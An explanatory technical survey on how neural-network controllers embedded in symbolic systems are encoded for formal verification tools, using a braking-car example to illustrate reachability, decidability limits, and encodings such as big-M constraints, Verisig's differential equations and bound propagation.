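# Translating systems that combine neural networks with symbolic models into forms that formal verification tools can analyse

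## What are hybrid neural-symbolic systems, and what can verification tools read?

A hybrid neural-symbolic system combines a trained neural network with parts that engineers have written explicitly, such as a state machine, a program or the differential equations of a physical process. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition for verification tools, describes a typical case called VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. VerticalCAS contains nine small neural networks, one for each piece of advice that the pilot may have received a second earlier, such as "do not climb". An ordinary program selects the network that matches the previous advice and runs it on the altitude difference, the climb rate and the time left. The program then issues the highest-scoring of the nine possible pieces of advice, and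 equations of motion give the situation one second later. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a robotics design in which neural networks sit inside a behaviour tree, a tree of checks and actions that a robot works through from the top each time it receives a signal.

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a system has a precisely stated property, called its specification. Unlike a test, which exercises some behaviours of the real system, a proof covers every behaviour of a mathematical model of it. Each verification tool accepts only models of a particular form, but the parts of a hybrid system come in different forms, such as a file of numerical weights, program code and sometimes differential equations. To prove anything about the whole system, someone must first translate the parts into a form that one tool accepts, or divide them between several tools.

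The US defence research agency DARPA has funded work on this problem. In its 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, DARPA asked for ways to map combined neural and symbolic parts into "representations suitable for formal analysis", and listed state machines and differential equations among the symbolic parts. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), a presentation to applicants, describes a newer DARPA programme that requires automatic proofs for systems combining at least one machine-learning technique with at least one automated-reasoning technique.

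### World, software and network

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write such a system as W(S(N)), where W is a model of the world, S is the conventional software and N is the neural network. Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. W describes how the wind pushes the car. S stores the last two readings of a noisy position sensor and calls the network at fixed intervals, and N turns the two readings into a change of velocity. The car must never leave the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per unit of time and the sensor's error is at most 0.25.

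Control engineers call the physical process in this arrangement the plant. The controller is the part that reads the plant's state and chooses the next action. Together they form a closed loop, in which each acts on the other over time.

Most networks in this field are feedforward, meaning that numbers pass through a fixed series of layers without looping back. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. In the networks that verifiers handle, the most common such function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights and constants so that the outputs fit the data.

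The world model W and the software S contain quantities with names and meanings, such as distance and velocity, so a person can prove facts about these quantities one at a time and then combine them. This kind of reasoning is hard to apply to the network N because it is what Daggitt and colleagues call "sub-symbolic". N is still an exact formula, but the numbers inside it have no agreed meaning, so nobody could state a useful lemma about them. Even the small cruise controller among the competition's benchmarks has five layers of 20 neurons each.

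### The braking car

A much smaller system shows the same parts. A car starts between 4 and 5 metres from a wall. Every T = 0.5 seconds it reads its distance x from the wall, and it then drives towards the wall at a constant speed of N(x) metres per second until the next reading, where

N(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

W is the differential equation dx/dt = −u, where x is the distance to the wall in metres and u is the current speed. S is the timer that takes a reading every half second and holds u fixed in between. The network has two hidden ReLU neurons. It sets the speed to 2 at 3 metres or more, to x − 1 between 1 and 3 metres, and to 0 within 1 metre of the wall. The specification is that x stays above 0.

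The reading after x is x − 0.5·N(x). At 4 metres, the two ReLUs produce 3 and 1, so the speed is 2 and the car covers 1 metre before the next reading. The first five readings are 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 metres. Once the car is within 3 metres of the wall, each step halves its distance to the 1-metre mark, so it approaches the mark without reaching it.

A verifier that examines a network such as N alone usually receives a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs, and decides whether every input that satisfies P yields an output that satisfies Q (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). It does this by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns another aircraft system called ACAS Xu, the network must not advise "clear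 of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

For the braking car, a verifier could prove in this way that N(x) never exceeds 2 and that N(x) = 0 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. Both facts still hold if the timer runs slower, with T = 2.5 seconds, but every permitted start then ends in a collision. From 4 metres, the car drives at 2 metres per second for 2.5 seconds and ends 1 metre past the wall. From 5 metres, it arrives exactly at the wall. The car's safety depends on T and the law of motion, neither of which appears in N.

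*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural drug-delivery system, concludes that, in general, tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that a closed loop stays safe over time. A condition on the network can still establish this if someone first derives it from the car's motion. For T = 0.5, the condition is that 0.5·N(x) < x for every x > 0. Daggitt and colleagues build their compositional proof rule on conditions derived in this way.

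### Properties and guarantees

The requirement that x stay above 0 is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. If the car violates it, a finite part of its run is enough to show the violation. A liveness property requires that something good happen eventually, for instance that the car come within 1.1 metres of the wall. No finite part of a run can refute this, because the good event may still happen later. If the event has a deadline, a finite run can show a failure. For example, one benchmark in the competition requires a small vehicle to reach a target region within 10 seconds, so a 10-second run is long enough to show that it failed. All the competition's requirements have a fixed time window like this, the longest being 40 seconds.

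The trace from 4 metres covers only one of the infinitely many starting points between 4 and 5 metres, so many tools calculate with whole sets of states. A system's reachable set contains every state it can reach from its permitted starting states. For the braking car, the interval from 4 to 5 metres becomes 3 to 4 at the next reading, then 2 to 3, then 1.5 to 2, then 1.25 to 1.5.

These intervals are exact. With curved motion and hundreds of neurons, exact sets become impractical to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set or model that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. If the larger set does not reach the wall, the car cannot hit it. An abstraction applies the same idea to a whole model by replacing it with a simpler one, which is sound if it includes all the original's behaviours.

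Abstraction can cause false alarms, which are reported violations that exist only in the abstraction. Suppose an abstraction records only which 2-metre stretch of road the car is in (0 to 2, 2 to 4 or 4 to 6). The car enters the stretch from 0 to 2, which includes the wall, so a tool working on this model must report a possible collision, even though the real car never comes closer than 1 metre to the wall.

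A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if it can always settle the question, given enough time. Simulation is not a sound way to prove safety, because an untried run could be unsafe however many safe runs have been tried. The verification tool CORA does not rely on simulation alone to report faults either. When a simulated run breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets before reporting the violation.

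Over-approximating tools are usually sound and often incomplete. On a benchmark in which one spacecraft docks with another, the simulations seemed stable, but the set CORA computed grew so fast over the 40 seconds that the tool returned no verdict. Some network verifiers are also incomplete so that they can handle larger networks. Others, as Daggitt and colleagues note, regain completeness by splitting the question into cases and checking each one.

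### The forms that tools accept

A transition system, one of two kinds of model that recur throughout the field, is a set of states, some of them starting states, with rules for which states may follow each state. The braking car's readings form a transition system whose states are the possible values of x and whose rule leads from x to x − 0.5·N(x). Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of such a model for a violation of the specification.

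A hybrid automaton is a state machine whose modes each contain differential equations, with conditions for staying in a mode and for switching between modes. The braking car needs only one mode. Its variables are the distance x, the held speed u and a clock c, which follow dx/dt = −u, du/dt = 0 and dc/dt = 1. The automaton may stay in the mode while c is at most 0.5. When c reaches 0.5, the automaton jumps back into the same mode, resetting c to 0 and setting u to N(x).

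The table lists the main forms. SMT solvers, in the first row, decide whether a logical formula about numbers or other data has a solution. Mixed-integer solvers do similar work for linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A theorem prover lets a person or a program build a proof, and it checks every step.

| Form | Tools | The braking car in this form | What the form cannot express |
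|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic constraints | SMT and mixed-integer solvers; network verifiers such as Marabou | Unknowns x₀, x₁, x₂, each computed from the one before; is there a solution with x₂ ≤ 0? | More readings than somebody has written out; differential equations, until somebody replaces them by arithmetic |
| Finite transition systems | nuXmv | Half-metre cells of road, with an arrow to every cell where the next reading can fall | Exact real-valued positions; motion between readings |
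| Hybrid automata, differential equations with sets of starting states | CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach, immrax | One mode with dx/dt = −u, and a jump every 0.5 s that sets u to N(x) | Probabilities; rich data such as lists of any length |
| Markov models | PRISM | The same cells, with a probability on each arrow | Exact real-valued positions; chances that nobody can put a number on |
| Hybrid programs | KeYmaera X | Repeat any number of times: set u to N(x), then follow dx/dt = −u for at most 0.5 s | Probabilities; in practice, networks of realistic size |
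| Higher-order logic | Rocq, Isabelle/HOL | A function from one reading to the next, and a theorem about every number of readings | Very little in principle; in practice, networks of realistic size |

Constraints suit the network best because a feedforward network consists only of arithmetic. Most network verifiers read the network from one file and the query from another, which is written in VNN-LIB, a small language of inequalities. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that its first version can refer to only one network at a time, cannot mention hidden neurons and has no formally defined meaning. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) fixes all three problems and also lets a query apply networks more than once. In principle, a query could then chain together a few readings of the braking car, but only a fixed number.

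For state machines and planners, finite transition systems are the natural target. Serbinowska and colleagues translate behaviour trees into the language of nuXmv, a model checker. In their main example, a drone moves on a grid with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 19. The nuXmv engine that their tool normally uses needs such finite ranges. This engine can check specifications in linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen along each single run, and in computation tree logic, which can also require that some good continuation exists from every point. The developers' own list, *Features*, also includes unbounded integers, real numbers and SMT-based algorithms for systems with infinitely many states. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that a user who needs those types loses computation tree logic but keeps linear temporal logic and invariants, which are conditions that hold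 at the start and that every step preserves, so that they hold forever.

Reachability tools analyse the physical model directly. The competition's standard problem is a plant dx/dt = f(x, u) whose input u comes from a feedforward network that receives samples of the state. Some tools support less than the table suggests. CORA did not support VerticalCAS, which has discrete steps and nine networks, so CORA's developers built a custom algorithm for that benchmark. Another tool, immrax, accepts only controllers that respond continuously, so its developers leave out the step that holds u constant between samples.

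For the braking car, that omission would reduce the model to dx/dt = −N(x), which does not contain T. The modelled car approaches the 1-metre mark and never hits the wall. A proof of this would be correct for the model, but the real car with T = 2.5 would still drive into the wall. Reachability tools are also limited in practice to bounded time because, as *Vancomycert* explains, their approximation errors compound from step to step. No algorithm can answer every reachability question about hybrid automata.

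A Markov model attaches a probability to each transition, and a checker such as PRISM can then compute results such as the probability of a collision within 100 readings. This form suits the braking car if its sensor fails once in a hundred readings. The accuracy of the result depends on how accurate that failure rate is, and the rate must be measured or assumed.

Hybrid programs and higher-order logic can cover unlimited running time. A hybrid program is a short program that can combine differential equations with assignments, tests, choices and loops, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for statements about such programs. Higher-order logic, the language of general-purpose provers, can express even more. Daggitt and colleagues state the safety of their crosswind car as a theorem about every finite list, however long, of wind shifts and sensor errors within the permitted bounds. But a person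 usually has to guide the proof, and the network itself is hard to include in either form.

PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, has about 3,500 operators, and a trained network may have millions of weights. Earlier attempts to put a concrete network inside Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the industrial prover Imandra supported only three operators, and all had trouble scaling. Daggitt and colleagues therefore leave the network outside the prover. The prover treats it as an unknown function with a contract, which states what a component guarantees if its assumptions hold. A network verifier then has to show that the trained network satisfies the contract.

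## Which questions about these systems can a computer decide?

For some questions about hybrid systems, no algorithm can give an answer in every case, whatever tool or translation an engineer chooses. Other questions have a general algorithm, but it can take too long to be practical. Both limits apply to whole classes of cases, such as all pairs of a ReLU network and a query about it, so a single case, such as the braking car, may still be easy.

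A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm stops with the right answer in every case. Only a decidable question can have a verifier that is both sound and complete. A question is semi-decidable if an algorithm stops whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when it is no. The classic example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Running the program confirms a yes once it stops, but while it is still running, it might stop later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides the halting problem.

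Decidable questions differ in how much computation they need. A question is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A question in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other question in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete question or proved that none exists.

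### One pass through a ReLU network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the network verifier Reluplex, published a proof that the basic query about a ReLU network is NP-complete when its conditions on inputs and outputs are linear inequalities. Their certificate was an input that satisfies the query, which a computer can check by running the network on it. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found that this argument has a gap, because inputs are real numbers and Katz and colleagues had not shown that a satisfying input always has a reasonably short description.

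Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with a different certificate, which records whether each ReLU's sum is negative (inactive) or not (active). Once this pattern is fixed, every neuron is a linear function and the query becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. For example, suppose the query is whether the braking car ever drives at 1.5 metres per second. If ReLU(x − 1) is active and ReLU(x − 3) is not, x lies between 1 and 3 and the speed is x − 1, so x = 2.5 is a solution. The repair also closes the gap in the original proof, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with a short description.

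Two neurons give at most four patterns, but the competition's small cruise controller has 100 neurons and could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, trying every pattern takes polynomial time.

Katz and colleagues showed that the query is at least as hard as any problem in NP by translating 3-SAT into it. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause without negations, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. The clause values add up to the number of clauses only if every clause holds.

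But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, so the translation needs a part that rules them out. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small constant ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1, but with ε = 0.1, x = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also corrected this part in a later version, but did not fix the gap about the certificate.

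Sälzer and Lange proved that the query stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer, or when all weights and constants come from three values: 0, one positive number and one negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the query is NP-complete for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. With one neuron per layer, the query can be decided in polynomial time. The cases of two and three neurons are open.

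### The closed loop over unlimited time

The problem takes a lot of computation for a network on its own, and it becomes undecidable when the network is put in a loop. Earlier work had shown that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants, even without a controller. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that it remains undecidable even when the plant only copies the controller's output into the next state.

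Their proof uses a ReLU network as a computer. A two-counter machine is a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it (leaving 0 at 0), jumps to another line if a counter is 0, or stops. Marvin Minsky showed that the halting problem is undecidable even for these machines.

The state of the loop consists of three numbers: the current line pc, known as the program counter, and the counters c₀ and c₁. On each pass the network must carry out line pc and no other. For every line ℓ except the stop line, it therefore contains a gadget that tests whether pc equals ℓ:

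z₁ = max(0, pc − ℓ + 1)
z₂ = max(0, z₁ − 1)
a = max(0, z₁ − 2z₂)

If pc is below ℓ, all three values are 0. If pc = ℓ, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so a = 1. If pc = ℓ + 1, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, so a = 0. For later lines, z₁ − 2z₂ is negative, so a is still 0. Therefore a is 1 only on line ℓ.

To add 1 to c₀ on line ℓ, the rest of the network outputs c₀ + a and pc + a. These additions have no effect on other lines, where a is 0. To subtract 1, it uses max(0, c₀ − a). A jump needs a neuron such as max(0, a − c₀), which is 1 only if line ℓ is current and c₀ is 0. The network can multiply this neuron's output by the length of the jump.

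All the line gadgets run side by side, and all but one simply copy the state. A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, so the network adds up their outputs and subtracts k − 2 copies of the old state. Take a three-line program:

- Line 0: add 1 to c₀.
- Line 1: if c₁ is 0, jump to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

Suppose pc = 0, c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0. The gadget for line 0 outputs (1, 2, 0), and the gadget for line 1 copies the old state, (0, 1, 0). Their sum is (1, 3, 0), and subtracting the old state once leaves (1, 2, 0), the correct next state.

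This program never stops, because c₁ is always 0. Simulation would never prove this, since c₀ keeps growing and no state ever repeats. In general, the loop reaches a state with pc = k − 1 exactly when the program reaches its stop line. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such loops would therefore decide the halting problem.

The networks in the proof have 3 inputs, 3 outputs, 6 hidden layers and integer weights, and the loop has a single starting state. Only the width of the layers grows with the program. Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the depth to one hidden layer by placing the old layers side by side. The resulting network needs more inputs and outputs, and takes seven passes round the loop to compute what the original computes in one.

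The counters can grow without limit, unlike the numbers in any real controller, but the question remains undecidable even when the numbers stay in a fixed range. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves this for networks with at most four neurons per layer that repeatedly update four numbers between 0 and 1. The proof stores a computer's memory in the base-4 digits of these numbers, using only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves a gap between numbers that begin with 1 and numbers that begin with 3, so a continuous function can read the leading digit. Verifiers usually check a whole box of starting states, most of which contain other digits. When the simulation reads one of these invalid digits, the fourth number rises above 0 and stays there, so the target can exclude such runs.

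This construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. A loop whose whole state is three 64-bit numbers has at most 2¹⁹² states, so an algorithm could in principle follow every run until it repeats a state, which makes the question decidable, though hardly practical. Modelling machine arithmetic exactly is computationally hard even for a single pass. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that checking low-precision networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

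### Finding violations without proving safety

Reachability is still semi-decidable for many plants. From a single starting state, an algorithm can run the loop and stop if it reaches the target. For an interval of starting states, Schilling and Zimmermann use Büchi automata, which are finite state machines that read infinite strings of symbols and accept a string if they pass through an accepting state infinitely often. A real number can be written as such a string, with a sign followed by binary digits, and an automaton can read several numbers in parallel, one digit of each at a time.

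Sälzer and colleagues had already shown how to build, for any ReLU network with rational weights, an automaton that accepts exactly the pairs made up of an input and the network's output for it. Schilling and Zimmermann's method covers every plant for which such an automaton also exists. These include plants that switch between finitely many modes according to linear inequalities and follow a linear rule in each mode. The method covers the braking car if only its readings count, since its rule is x − T·u.

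The algorithm combines the automata for the network and the plant into one automaton for a single round, then chains k copies of it together. It adds the conditions for the starting and target states and checks whether the result accepts any string. It does this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an accepted string. For the braking car with T = 2.5, it finds the collision at k = 1. With T = 0.5, the car is safe, so the search never ends. The method therefore eventually finds any violation that exists, but it never proves that there is none.

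### Sigmoid networks

Some networks use the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) in place of ReLU, which makes it harder to tell whether questions about even a single pass are decidable. Alfred Tarski showed that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication and comparison. He left open whether this remains true if they also use the exponential function, as statements about sigmoid networks do.

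Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Verisig* that the question is decidable for networks with one hidden layer under certain conditions. Their proof removes the exponentials by a change of variable. Take a neuron that computes σ(2y + b) from an input y. With z = e⁻ʸ, its output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇz²), which involves only arithmetic in z if e⁻ᵇ is rational. The weights must also be rational, and each input needs an interval whose endpoints, when divided by the product of the weights' denominators, have rational exponentials. For this neuron, an interval from 0 to 1 does not meet this condition because e is irrational, but one from 0 to ln 2.7, about 0.993, does. Ivanov and colleagues consider the conditions mild because tiny changes to a network's parameters can satisfy them.

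The trick fails with a second hidden layer, whose neurons take exponentials of the first layer's outputs. For these networks, Ivanov and colleagues show that the question is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, explain why algorithms need this conjecture from number theory. A program can check whether an expression built from log 2, log 3 and log 5 is positive by calculating more digits until the sign is clear, but it never stops if the value is exactly 0. The conjecture implies that such zeros occur only for algebraic reasons, which an algorithm can find and prove. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm might run forever on some inputs, but it would never return a wrong answer.

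The conjecture remains unproved. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) still assume it in their new approach to proving decidability, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. In the opposite direction, Isac and colleagues proved that an algorithm for all networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic activation NLReLU would answer Tarski's question. Their proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, so an algorithm for ordinary sigmoid networks might be easier to find.

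Allowing a small tolerance avoids the open problem. A question is delta-decidable if it becomes decidable once every constraint is relaxed by a chosen rational number δ > 0. Ivanov and colleagues establish delta-decidability for sigmoid networks of any depth by rewriting the network as differential equations. Suppose the query is whether a network's output speed can reach 2.1, and δ is 0.01. If the solver finds that no output reaches 2.09, the real network's output stays below 2.1. If the highest speed is 2.095, the solver may report a violation that cannot occur. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues show that a similar query with a tolerance is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even with six neurons per layer.

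### Four ways out

Most tools limit how long the system runs. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, includes a finite number of steps, T, in its definition of a neural feedback system. For their narrow ReLU networks, Bournez and colleagues showed that the problem with this limit is NP-complete if complexity is measured against T itself. If it is measured against the number of digits in T, the problem is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. A short limit therefore helps, but a limit of a trillion steps, which takes few digits to write down, may be useless.

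Another response is to over-approximate and accept that the tool will sometimes finish without a verdict. Ivanov and colleagues analysed their translated networks with Flow*, which over-approximates and does not guarantee an answer, instead of dReach, which guarantees one up to δ. They chose Flow* because it could handle a few hundred neurons per layer, while dReach could handle only a few dozen variables in their examples.

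Engineers can also restrict the system itself, for instance by using few ReLUs or a finite set of states. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggests special architectures, or training methods that make the finished network easy to verify.

Finally, a person can supply an invariant. For the braking car, x ≥ 1 works because it holds at the start, and a car at least 1 metre from the wall is still at least 1 metre away at the next reading. Checking that step involves only one pass through the network, even if the system runs forever. Some programs search for invariants automatically, but no search can succeed for every safe system. If every safe ReLU loop had an invariant made of finitely many linear inequalities, one algorithm could try all such candidates while another looked for violations. One of the two would always stop, which would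 make reachability decidable. Since reachability is undecidable, some safe loops have no such invariant.

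## How is a trained network rewritten as constraints or equations?

Most solvers can handle a network's weighted sums directly, so an encoding mainly has to replace the non-linear functions with a form the chosen solver can handle. In the formulas below, z is the weighted sum that enters a neuron and y is the neuron's output.

### Splitting each ReLU into two cases

A ReLU with input z and output y is either off, with z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or on, with z > 0 and y = z. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses these two cases to translate ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". The translation writes each ReLU as a choice between the two cases and uses each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs.

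For the braking car, whose ReLUs have the sums x − 1 and x − 3, the four patterns are:

- Both off: x ≤ 1, and N(x) = 0.
- First on, second off: 1 < x ≤ 3, and N(x) = x − 1.
- Both on: x > 3, and N(x) = (x − 1) − (x − 3) = 2.
- First off, second on: impossible, because x would have to be at most 1 and greater than 3.

A solver proves that the speed never exceeds 2 by checking that N(x) > 2 has no solution in any of the three possible cases.

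This encoding is exact, and SMT solvers accept it directly. The formula's length grows polynomially with the network's size, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. The logic can also describe several networks or several runs at once. One of Bollig's examples is the property that a small network and a large one choose the same class for every input in a region. If this holds, an engineer could safely use the small network in place of the large one in that region.

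### Turning the choice into a whole number

Mixed-integer solvers do not accept "or", because all their inequalities must hold together. The big-M encoding therefore expresses the choice as a whole-number variable d that must be 0 or 1. It also needs a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0 on the sum z:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·d
y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. If d = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0.

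Suppose the braking car is between 2 and 5 metres from the wall. The first ReLU's sum lies between 1 and 4, so it is always on and needs no d. The second ReLU's sum lies between −1 and 2, so its upper limits are y₂ ≤ 2d and y₂ ≤ x − 3 + (1 − d). At x = 4, d = 0 would require y₂ to be both at most 0 and at least 1, which is impossible. So d must be 1, which gives the correct value, y₂ = 1.

The encoding is exact if the bounds are correct. It needs one whole-number variable for each ReLU that could be on or off, and solving time can grow exponentially with their number. General optimisers such as Gurobi accept the encoding.

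Tight bounds make the problem easier to solve. Solvers usually start with a simpler problem in which d can take any value between 0 and 1. At x = 2.5, where the second ReLU is off, this simpler problem allows y₂ to be as high as 1/3. With loose bounds of −100 and 100, it would allow y₂ to be as high as 49.75, and the solver would have to rule out many more impossible values by trying d = 0 and d = 1 separately. Tools therefore calculate bounds for every neuron first.

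### Sigmoids as differential equations

The big-M method can handle a sigmoid only approximately, by enclosing the curve between straight pieces. Ivanov and colleagues represent it exactly in their tool Verisig, using the fact that the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ). For a fixed sum z, let g(t) = σ(t·z). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2.

At time 1, g equals σ(z), the neuron's output. A reachability tool can therefore compute the output by following this equation for one unit of time. This time variable is artificial and unrelated to the plant's motion.

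Verisig turns a network with L layers, the last of them linear, into a hybrid automaton with L + 1 modes. If each hidden layer has N neurons, the automaton has N variables for the values of g and another N for the sums. It also has a clock and, for a network with one output, a variable for that output. The first mode holds the inputs and takes no time. When the automaton enters a hidden layer's mode, it calculates the new sums from the previous layer's outputs, sets every g to 1/2 and resets the clock. After one unit of time, it moves to the next mode. The final mode holds the result. The layers share the same variables, so an extra layer of the same width adds one mode and no variables.

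Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes

3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2)

for x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The automaton has three modes and six variables. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both sums are 0.9, so both g variables rise from 0.5 to about 0.711 and the output is about 5.69. All the weights are positive, so this is the lowest output. The highest, at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, is about 6.49.

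The same method works for tanh with a slightly different equation, but the braking car's ReLUs need another encoding. The conversion is exact, and only the analysis with Flow* over-approximates.

In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues compared this approach with a big-M encoding that used about 100 straight pieces per sigmoid and one whole-number variable per piece. They computed the output ranges of networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. Gurobi, which solved the big-M encoding, was faster for small networks and for wide, shallow ones. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. Gurobi's times were also harder to predict. In one series, it finished a nine-layer network much faster than an eight-layer one.

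### Encodings in bits

The encodings so far treat all quantities as real numbers. Networks on small chips are often quantised, meaning their weights and signals are whole numbers with a fixed number of bits. A bit-vector encoding describes the chip's arithmetic bit by bit, including rounding and overflow. Many SMT solvers accept such encodings and turn each addition or multiplication into a Boolean circuit.

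Suppose a programmer stores the braking car's distances in quarter metres as unsigned 5-bit numbers. These run from 0 to 31 and wrap around, so 2 − 4 gives 30. Unsigned numbers are never negative, so the ReLUs have no effect. If k is the stored distance, the network computes (k − 4) − (k − 12), which is always 8, or 2 metres per second. Starting from 4 metres, the car's readings are 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres, and it hits the wall. A verifier would find this error with a bit-vector encoding but not with a real-number encoding.

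In a binarised network, the weights and signals can only be +1 or −1. A neuron then counts how many inputs agree with their weights and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold. Take a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 that outputs +1 when the weighted sum is at least 0. It needs at least two agreements. If "true" stands for +1, this condition is

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃).

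A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of such clauses, can take this as input directly. Larger neurons need extra variables to keep count.

Both encodings are exact for the arithmetic they describe. Their size grows polynomially with the number of connections and bits, although solving them can take exponential time.

### Automata that read digits

*Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) builds the digit-reading automata used in Schilling and Zimmermann's search for violations. The construction starts with small automata for addition, multiplication by a constant, checking for a constant, and ReLU. The ReLU automaton reads z and y in parallel and checks that y equals z if z has a plus sign, or that y is 0 if z has a minus sign. It has to allow for numbers with more than one binary form, such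 as 12, which is both 1100.000… and 1011.111…. Combining the small automata gives an automaton for a neuron, then for a layer. To join two layers, the construction matches the outputs of one with the inputs of the next and then deletes these intermediate digits.

The automaton is exact, but its number of states can be exponential in the total length of the network's weights and constants. Checking whether it accepts anything takes time proportional to its size, so the hard part is building it. No construction can avoid the exponential growth in general unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Sälzer and colleagues describe their approach as "conceptual rather than practical". However, one automaton captures the network's entire behaviour, so it can be used for many queries, including comparisons with other networks.

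### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers start with an over-approximation and make it more precise only where needed. The simplest kind is interval propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value from those of the previous layer. For the braking car between 4 and 5 metres, the first ReLU's output lies between 3 and 4 and the second's between 1 and 2. The true speed is always 2, but subtracting these intervals gives a speed between 1 and 3 because the calculation doesn't take into account that both neurons depend on the same x.

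Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the inputs. Here both ReLUs are on, so the expressions are x − 1 and x − 3, and their difference is exactly 2.

If a ReLU could be on or off, no single line matches it, so the method encloses it between two lines. This is called a linear relaxation. With bounds l and u on the sum, the lines are

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l) and y ≥ α·z,

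where the tool can choose any α between 0 and 1. Every real behaviour of the ReLU satisfies both inequalities, but so do some values of y that the ReLU never produces.

Suppose a tool tries to prove that N(x) ≤ 2 for every x between 0 and 5. The first ReLU's sum lies between −1 and 4, so the upper line is y₁ ≤ 0.8x. The lower line for the second ReLU is y₂ ≥ α(x − 3). Subtracting gives

N(x) ≤ 0.8x − α(x − 3).

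With α = 0, this bound reaches 4 at x = 5. The best choice, α = 0.8, makes the bound 2.4 everywhere. Relaxation has kept the method sound but made it incomplete, and the tool cannot yet prove the property because 2.4 is still above 2.

Branch-and-bound recovers the lost precision by splitting the problem. Here the tool can split on the second ReLU:

- Off: x is at most 3 and y₂ = 0. The first ReLU's sum now lies between −1 and 2, so the upper line becomes y₁ ≤ 2x/3, which is at most 2.
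- On: x is at least 3, so the first ReLU is on as well and the speed is exactly 2.

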